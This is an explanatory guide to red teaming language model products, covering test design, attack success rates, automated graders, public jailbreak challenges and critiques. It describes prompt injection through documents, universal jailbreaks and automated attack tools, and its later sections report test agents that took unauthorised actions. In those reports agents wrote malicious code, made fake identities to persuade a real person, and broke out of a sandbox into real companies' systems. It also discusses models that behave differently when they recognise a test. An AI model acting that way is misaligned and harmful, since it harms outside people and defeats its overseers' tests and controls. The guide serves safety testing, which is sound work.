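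Experts can concentrate on the harms they know best. Once the product has an interface, the developer can also assign testers to particular features so that none goes untested. Rotating assignments between rounds brings fresh ideas for testing each harm, but testers need time to learn their new area.

Each tester needs written instructions on what to look for, how long to spend and how to record a finding. Microsoft suggests recording the date, the prompt, the output and any identifier that lets someone reproduce the exchange. A shared spreadsheet is often enough, and it lets testers borrow ideas from each other and avoid repeating work.

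### From open exploration to a set of prompts

In the first round, Microsoft wants testers to explore freely and document anything problematic. Testers who look only for harms the developer has already thought of are unlikely to find others. The team then turns the findings into a list of harms, with definitions and examples, to guide later rounds. Testers keep adding to the list, and the developer prioritizes the harms by how severe they are and where they are likely to appear.

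Next, the team assembles prompts that it can run repeatedly. Google suggests starting with public test sets to get a baseline and writing new prompts where those sets don't cover the product. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* warns that very capable models can score close to 99% on public sets, which leaves almost no room to measure an improvement.

The prompts should vary in length, vocabulary, tone and topic, and include both plain questions and indirect requests. Existing filters will probably catch openly abusive language, so a set full of insults would mostly test the filters. Google also advises against prompts whose outputs could fit several labels, such as hate speech and obscenity, because raters and software may handle them inconsistently.

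Even a fairly large set of prompts leaves few for each combination of rule and use. If the clinic has six rules and four kinds of use, 400 prompts give about 17 for each combination. A combination with no failures in 17 attempts could still have a true failure rate of 16%.

### Finding a harm and measuring it

A tester who finds a weakness will often keep probing it, so ten examples of the same wrong dose in the results may only mean that one pharmacist kept testing for it. This is one reason Microsoft separates finding harms from measuring them.

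To measure a harm, the team has to run and label a fixed set of prompts the same way each time. Microsoft recommends exploring manually first, because a team can't measure a harm it hasn't thought of. The results still apply only to the test prompts, not to the clinic's live traffic.

Testing the model and the application separately, as Microsoft advises, helps a developer locate the source of a failure. Suppose that the clinic runs the same 400 prompts on three versions (the figures are invented):

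| Version tested | Violations in 400 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model with the provider's safety system | 20 | 5% |
| The clinic's application without its own protections | 44 | 11% |
| The clinic's application with its own protections | 12 | 3% |

Something in the application, perhaps an out-of-date leaflet, has more than doubled the violations, and the clinic's protections are hiding most of the increase. Testing only the model would have missed the problem, while testing only the finished application would have shown a fairly low violation rate and given the clinic no reason to check its leaflets.

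### OpenAI's external red teaming

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used outside testers up to November 2024. OpenAI's own staff first chose the areas to test by asking what could go wrong, who could be harmed and who might cause the harm. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned with misleading pictures and bias.

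OpenAI recruits individual experts in a subject or in adversarial testing, academic groups, and companies that specialise in red teaming. It also considers testers' location, languages, age, gender and education. Outsiders can supply knowledge the company lacks, for example of regional politics, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that their independence makes the results more trustworthy. However, OpenAI still decides which versions the testers see, which limits that independence.

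| Version the testers receive | What they can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without protections | What the model is capable of | Harder to use, and unlike the eventual product |
| Unreleased, with some protections | Whether the model refuses when it should | Still safer or less safe than the eventual product |
| Unreleased, with model and system protections | Whether the filters around the model work | May lack enforcement, such as closing accounts |
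| Released | How the whole product behaves | Users already have it |

Testers may use the ordinary product, an API that lets them run prompts automatically, or a platform that shows several outputs side by side. They record each prompt and output, the type of harm, how serious it is and how they reached that rating.

OpenAI then has to decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy, and sometimes no policy covers it. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. That could help an impersonator, but it was also a malfunction, since the model was supposed to keep to a preset voice. OpenAI used the testers' data to build protections and an automated check for departures from that voice.

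For DALL-E 3, OpenAI turned expert testers' findings into repeatable tests. It used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like those the testers had written about harms such as self-harm imagery. Another language model normally rewrites a user's request before DALL-E 3 draws anything, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused each harmful request or changed it enough. OpenAI could then repeat the test on later versions without recruiting the testers again. But the generated prompts will tend to resemble the testers' examples, so this method is better at covering variations on a known harm than at finding a new one.

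External testing is expensive, and its results can become outdated when the model changes. Testers read disturbing material, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Early access may also give testers an advantage in their own research or business, and a newly discovered attack could leak. The most fundamental difficulty is that testers need more knowledge as models become more capable. For example, a tester has to be able to tell whether a laboratory procedure would work to reliably judge how dangerous it is.

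### Automated testing

In an automated test, one model generates hostile prompts, the product answers them and another model grades the answers. Microsoft sells a tool for this, which Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* describes. The company launched it as a preview in April 2025. A test runs as follows:

1. The developer connects the product and selects kinds of harm, such as violence or self-harm.
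2. The tool takes prepared prompts for each kind and can rewrite them in ways meant to get past the product's safeguards. A model trained to imitate a hostile user can also carry on a conversation.
3. The product responds. If the product is an agent, the tool also examines what the agent does with other software.
4. A grading model decides whether each response is a violation.
5. The tool reports the share of attempts that succeeded, for each kind of harm and each technique.

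Before testing an agent, a person must confirm the list of prohibited actions, according to Microsoft (2025). For example, only a clinic knows whether its agent may cancel an appointment without asking. During the test, the agent uses simulated tools that contain invented data, so a successful attack exposes only a fake medical record.

Developers can build these tests into their software release process, so that every change to the product triggers a new run. This helps catch regressions, which are failures that a change introduces or brings back. Microsoft also recommends scheduled runs after release. Few developers could afford to bring in human testers that often.

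The tool has considerable gaps. Microsoft still calls it a preview and doesn't recommend it for production workloads. Its tests for leaks of sensitive data and for prohibited actions cover only single exchanges in English. It supports only agents that run on Microsoft's own platform, and it can't test their use of tools from outside Azure. If the clinic's agent books appointments through another company's software, the clinic has to test that part some other way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* also found that the open-source toolkit underlying Microsoft's tool was limited in tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long tasks.

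The graders also miss some harms. In a note on its safety evaluations, Microsoft says that its measure of hateful content covers some groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but not groups defined by disability, sexuality or religion, so a chatbot that insulted disabled patients might pass. Microsoft writes that the evaluations don't replace manual red teaming and that a person should review the results before deciding to release a product.

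Automated tests can also get a developer's account suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful text for grading often had that result.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce a violation. If 12 of 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 3%. Another 400 attempts would probably give a slightly different number, so the developer should report an interval as well. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assuming for now that the grader makes no mistakes, adds about two successes and two failures to the data:

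adjusted rate = (12 + 1.92) / (400 + 3.84) = 3.45%

95% interval = 3.45% ± 1.96 × √(0.0345 × 0.9655 / 403.84) = 1.7% to 5.2%

Suppose the clinic changes its filter and the next run produces 6 violations in 400 attempts. That is half the previous rate, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The interval also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Because outputs vary, testers may run each prompt several times. If the clinic's 400 attempts consisted of 40 prompts run ten times each, the 12 violations could come from as few as two prompts or as many as 12. The share of prompts that produced at least one violation would be between 5% and 30%, although the share of attempts would still be 3%. If only two of the 40 prompts produced violations, the interval for the share of prompts would run from roughly 1% to 17%.

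Published success rates often mix results from a single try with results from the best of many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt with the new method and graded the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, but they graded only a single response for the older method. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

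They also ran the 160 prompts from the questionable test set on one of the same models without disguising them. With fifty tries per prompt and a high randomness setting, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The original study had reported 31% with one try each. The two studies used different graders, but a gap this large suggests that repeated tries alone can account for much of a high success rate.

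Both ways of counting are valid. A patient who asks a question once faces something closer to the rate per attempt, while a determined attacker can keep trying. The clinic should report both rates, along with the number of attempts.

When graders score severity instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, developers must also choose which scores count as failures. Microsoft defines a "defect rate" as the share of outputs above a chosen severity threshold, and suggests that developers adjust the threshold to suit their field. Adjusting it makes sense for a clinic, where even mild encouragement of self-harm is serious, but a developer could also make a product look safer by raising the threshold between two tests.

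### Checking the grader against people

Labelling outputs takes much longer than generating them. Suppose the clinic tests ten kinds of harm with 50 prompts each and runs every prompt ten times, producing 5,000 outputs. If two raters each spend one minute on every output, the labelling takes about 167 hours in total. At six hours a day, each rater would need 14 working days, and they would have to start again after the next change to the product.

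A model can grade the outputs first. If it graded 4,500 of them with high confidence, the two raters could check the other 500 and a random 200 of the 4,500 in about 23 hours. They need to check the random 200 because high-confidence grades can be wrong.

Developers test a grader by having it and people label the same outputs. Microsoft did this with 500 short English texts for each kind of harm, scored for severity from 0 to 7. Approximate matches were common for sexual content and self-harm, and less common for violence and hate. The people and the grader used different versions of the guidelines, which explains part of the disagreement. Microsoft counted matches at several levels of tolerance, the loosest of which treats scores two points apart as a match. If the threshold for a violation were 4, a human score of 5 and an automated score of 3 would count as a match at that level, even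 though only the person found a violation.

The human labels also need checking, since raters often disagree. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before starting, and the researchers later checked 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The labellers judged whether a model had tried to comply with a harmful request, so instructions for making a weapon counted as harmful even if the weapon wouldn't work. A developer who cares only about usable instructions would need a different rule, which would give a lower attack success rate for the same outputs.

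Once a developer knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends a formula that researchers have long used for imperfect medical tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose the clinic's grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs as violations. The observed rate of 3% then gives an estimated true rate of (3% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or about 1.1%. Roughly 8 of the 12 reported violations would be false alarms.

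The correction adds uncertainty. If the clinic had estimated the grader's error rates from 100 violations and 100 acceptable outputs, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would run from 0 to 4.7%. Labelling another 900 acceptable outputs would lower the upper limit to 3.8%, compared with 4.6% for another 900 violations. A developer testing a fairly safe product should therefore have people label mostly acceptable outputs.

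Comparing models requires particular care because a grader may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each system's outputs. The grader's labels put the failure rate at 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it misses more of the first system's violations and raises more false alarms about the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that developers justify any decision to use the same grader error rates for several models. It also recommends stating how many human labels the correction is based on and what kinds of uncertainty the interval includes.

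Hostile prompts can produce odd, garbled outputs, so an automated grader that does well on ordinary text may do badly in an adversarial test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that people confirmed only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs that an automated grader had marked as harmful, though the percentages printed beside those counts appear to be swapped. Developers who use human labels to correct a test's results should collect those labels from the same test, not from a convenient older dataset.

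### Fixing failures and keeping the tests

Microsoft recommends writing a short report after each round, with the main problems, a link to the raw data and the plan for the next round. The report should also state which version the testers used and carry a warning if it contains disturbing examples. The developer can then change a filter, rewrite the product's instructions or, if it has the means, retrain the model. In the clinic's case, replacing the old leaflet might help more than any of these changes.

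The clinic can then rerun the same prompts to check whether the repair worked and, if it keeps them, whether a later change undoes it. Failures that people find in the running product belong in this collection too. Google suggests using product logs as a source of test prompts. Incidents that a reviewer has confirmed are especially good sources because they come from real users and someone has worked out what the answer should have been.

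Suppose that a nurse stops a draft that tells a patient with kidney disease to take the usual dose. To turn this into a permanent test, the clinic would:

1. Remove the patient's name and other identifying details, but keep the kidney disease, because the failure depends on it.
2. Save the whole prompt, including the clinic's instructions and any leaflet, along with the version of the model.
3. Write down what an acceptable answer must do, such as refer the patient to a pharmacist.
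4. Write variations with other medicines, other illnesses and other ways of asking.
5. Add similar questions that the product should answer, such as one from a patient without kidney disease who asks what the leaflet says.
6. Run the whole group before every release.

The answerable questions matter because a product that refused everything would pass all the other tests. Harmless text that a filter wrongly blocked is worth saving for the same reason. The phrase "8-year-old laptop", which AI Dungeon's filter flagged, would have made a good permanent test.

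One clean run doesn't show that the problem is gone. If the wrong answer originally appeared in one run out of twenty, the clinic needs about 60 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is now lower.

The clinic should also withhold some of the variations from the people repairing the filter. If they see every test, they may adjust the filter until it recognises those exact sentences, and a patient who words the question differently will still get the wrong dose. Google does something similar with its own models. A group outside the development team runs separate evaluations at major milestones, and the developers learn only the general results.

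## What adversarial testing finds and what it misses

Adversarial tests of language model products nearly always find failures. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned and is evidence about the kinds of weakness that exist, but it doesn't report how many products failed or how often.

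One weakness was outside the model. A video-processing application used an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach the service's internal systems. The service's operator updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment. A tester who only sent prompts to the model would have missed the problem. The team also found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical methods that need access to the model's internals, so both small developers and attackers can find a lot without specialists.

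Some failures occur without an attacker. Microsoft's testers posed as users who had lost a loved one or were thinking of hurting themselves. They also gave an image generator prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and counted by hand which genders the images showed. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when it reaches a well-meaning user, such as a patient who asks the clinic a plain question and is told the wrong dose, than when it reaches someone who worked to extract it.

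### A competition to break AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a much larger test and does give rates. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings. In one, the agent was supposed to keep other patients' medical records private. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies. Software judged the attempts first, and experts from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could settle appeals.

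Participants in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. The success rate was 3.4% by attempt but 12.7% by session, because a session could contain many attempts. By a third measure it was 100%, because every model had failed repeatedly across all the forbidden behaviours by the end.

Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they came directly from the user and in 27.1% when they reached the agent through outside material, such as a document. If the same pattern holds in clinics, an agent that reads incoming letters would be more vulnerable than one that only answers patients' questions.

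The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. A single attempt broke the rules for 20 to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and most models failed on nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts. Since the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures apply to a well-informed attacker rather than a typical one. The models are also more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The organisers found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, which is a reason not to assume a newer model is safer without testing it.

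### What a 1% success rate means

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
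|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attackers show a similar pattern. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a platform where users try to break language models set up as puzzles. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried. They averaged about 32 attempts per puzzle, and the formula predicts that they would solve 47% at that rate. The close match is partly luck, because the share of attempts that succeeded varied from 28% on the easiest puzzles to 0.03% on the hardest.

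Attempts are rarely independent, because people learn from their failures and improve their chances. But an average success rate can also hide that repetition is useless for some prompts. Suppose a clinic tests 100 prompts and finds an average success rate of 1%. If every prompt has a 1% chance, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries each. If one prompt always works and the others never do, only that one will succeed, however many times the clinic tries the others.

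In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most randomness settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness. At higher settings, more prompts had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

Monitoring can limit how long an attacker keeps trying. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With five accounts, the chance would be 60%, so it matters whether a provider can recognise a banned user who returns.

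### Anthropic's public tests

Anthropic has repeatedly invited outsiders to attack the classifiers it built to stop Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. It was looking mainly for a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a single method that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in the first test, 183 people tried for two months to find a universal jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. The accompanying research paper of the same name estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

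In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public test with eight questions, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. All four did so in the last two days, so a five-day test would have missed them.

The public test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants got immediate feedback from software on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the test, though it could have updated them in a running product. The grading software also made mistakes. It returned a refusal instead of a grade for about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that 0.26% would have had a different result on a second run.

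The developer Willison objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, because a method that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. This is a reasonable objection, since someone who wants to know one dangerous thing doesn't need the other answers. In later tests, Anthropic partly addressed it by also counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", methods that get answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

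Further testing showed that the classifiers could miss harm when they judged prompts and outputs separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the repair. The new classifiers read each output together with its prompt, and a cheap first check passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Human testers attacked four versions:

| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
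|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Reads prompt and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the first version's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the underlying model between some of the tests. The evidence that the classifiers now block fewer harmless requests is stronger, since it comes from a month of real traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the refusal rate on harmless queries fell to 0.05%, 87% lower than with the original system.

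Participants in the reward programme found no single method that got the third version to answer all the questions nearly in full. Expert testers outside the programme did find one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The programme's result alone would therefore have made the system look stronger than it was. The same caution applies to the final version, for which nobody had found a universal jailbreak after 1,700 hours of testing.

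### People and software as testers

Those experts combined their own skill with automated tools, and other evidence suggests that neither is enough alone. On Crucible, users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of their puzzles, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But users chose their own approach, and those who could write a program may have been better attackers to begin with. Mulla and colleagues also counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so part of the advantage may come from making more attempts. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible.

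*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that human and automated attacks are difficult to compare, because human attackers range from beginners to experts and an automated attempt costs far less than a manual one. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that automated methods find effective inputs that no person would think to write, while people have invented strategies that automated methods don't find on their own. Bullwinkel and colleagues use software to test more widely, but rely on specialists to judge outputs in fields such as medicine.

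### Why rates from different tests can't be compared

Developers and journalists often treat attack success rates like crash-test scores, but the published figures measure different things.

| Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent competition | Attempts that succeeded | 3.4% |
| Agent competition | Sessions that succeeded | 12.7% |
| Crucible | Attempts that succeeded | 2.0% |
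| Crucible | Puzzles that a user eventually solved | 49% |
| Anthropic's automated test with classifiers, 2025 | Prepared attack prompts that got through | 4.4% |
| Anthropic's human test, previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per query | 0.002% |

The last two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, although both are for the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers. In the automated test, Anthropic used 10,000 prompts modelled largely on the most effective known attacks. In the human test, every failed experiment counted as a query, and an attack had to work on most of the questions to count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

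Even rates from the same test can mislead. In the agent competition, OpenAI's o3 was added after participants had already practiced for weeks, which may have raised its measured rate. Graders can also be unfair to particular models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer but rarely made that mistake with other models.

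A fair comparison needs the same attacks, rules and graders for every model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a July 2026 test by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, that nearly met this standard. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons.

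| Model | Universal jailbreaks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

These differences are far too large to be chance. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 1,500 attacks suggests a success rate below about 0.2% for attacks assembled in the same way, but this doesn't cover unpublished techniques. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than it is worth, so the cost is in some ways more useful than the success rate. But FAR.AI's cost figure covers only the search for a jailbreak, and an attacker who can't break one model can switch to another.

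### Gaps in the tests

What tests find depends on what their designers think of and how much time the testers have. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce, leaving harder ones untested. Researchers also concentrated on some harms more than others. Of the 104 papers in the survey, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaks of private information.

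Few tests cover many languages. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. All four are widely used, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say less common ones need further study. Translating English prompts isn't enough to test other languages, because what counts as harmful depends on local politics and culture.

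A test made up of single questions can't find failures that take a long conversation to develop. The models that Salmani and Lewis tested, for example, mostly looked safe in their first replies and much less so about fifty replies later.

Products also change after a test, and repairs can introduce new weaknesses. Sometimes a test is out of date before anyone uses it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), models solved it the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result shows what they can do rather than what a customer could get from them. AISI regards the result as a minimum. Once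 a model has solved a test, the test can't measure how much more capable the next model is.

A more fundamental problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of test prompts and always follows the rule when it does. The measured rate would be 1%. Running the same prompts again wouldn't reveal the error, because they would still contain the clues that identify them as a test. A developer can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on anonymised real conversations, and can have people check whether similar live conversations contain more violations. This is difficult to do safely for agents, because the invented patients and simulated tools that protect real people may also reveal that it is a test.

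### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, several agents under test reached real people and organisations. In August, AISI reported on tests of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a fictional cybersecurity scenario. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian-language article citing Reuters, reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's agent. In the most serious case, Anthropic's agent wrote malicious code and created fake online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. AISI found no actual damage.

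Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If that rate held, a laboratory that ran the scenario ten times would have a 57% chance of at least one such incident.

AISI's standard procedures allowed the agents to use the internet, so they hadn't broken out of its test environment. In a separate incident in July, an OpenAI agent did escape from its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing contractor, let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet. Anthropic disclosed a similar error and acknowledged that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests.

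Instructions alone are not enough to restrain an agent. In the AISI test, both of the unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agent were uses of the internet that its instructions prohibited. Before a test starts, someone should try to reach outside systems from inside the test environment and confirm that the connection fails. If the test requires internet access, a separate system should restrict which sites the agent can contact, and a person should be able to stop the run. The clinic, for instance, should test its booking agent on a copy of the booking system, with invented patients and no working passwords.

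Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, takes the fake identities as a sign that Mythos was aware its target was a real person and not part of the simulation. He told reporters that Anthropic therefore has less control over its models than it believes. If he is right, making a test more realistic won't by itself make an agent more careful.

### Is red teaming security theater?

Feffer and colleagues published the best-known criticism of red teaming in January 2024. They examined six exercises: one each by Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, two by Anthropic, and the public event at DEF CON. All six found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater", reassuring regulators and the public more than it protects them.

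The evidence is mostly about what companies did with the results of six adversarial testing exercises. None led to a decision not to release the model. The companies may have fixed the problems well enough to release the models, or intended to release them whatever the testers found. Outsiders often couldn't tell which, because there was no standard for reporting repairs. Examples of the harmful behaviour were published for only three exercises, and the full cost for none. Four exercises consisted of a single round of testing.

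Disclosure is the easiest response for companies. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions covering which version the testers attacked, what they were looking for, who they were, what resources they had and who is responsible for fixing the problems found. Publishing the attacks could help criminals, but a company can safely state what it spent and which risks it didn't test. Anthropic did fairly well by this standard in its 2025 public test. It reported the hours, the prizes and the grader's mistakes, and it disclosed that someone had won. Microsoft's paper on testing 100 of its products explains the team's methods but gives no overall results, so a customer can't tell from it whether a particular product is safe.

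Independent testing helps address a conflict of interest, since a company's own staff may hesitate to recommend blocking a release. Outsiders may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents at leading AI laboratories agreed that companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Independent testing has since expanded. AISI examines some models before release, and FAR.AI names the weakest products in its published results. But AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements, which give it no power to stop a release.

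Repeated testing has also become more common, at least at the largest companies. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, and Anthropic's four rounds of classifier tests let readers see whether the changes helped.

**Safe harbour** would be a provider's promise not to ban or sue researchers who test its products in good faith and follow rules such as reporting weaknesses privately. Reward programmes also give permission, but usually for one system and for questions the company has chosen. Under a safe harbour, researchers could choose their own questions, such as how a chatbot treats disabled patients or whether its protections work in Tamil. Attackers might pose as researchers, but providers could discourage this by requiring researchers to register first. The main providers have made the least progress on this point. OpenAI still bans unsolicited safety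 testing and Anthropic still bans unauthorised jailbreaking, so an outsider who finds a serious weakness may have broken the rules to find it.
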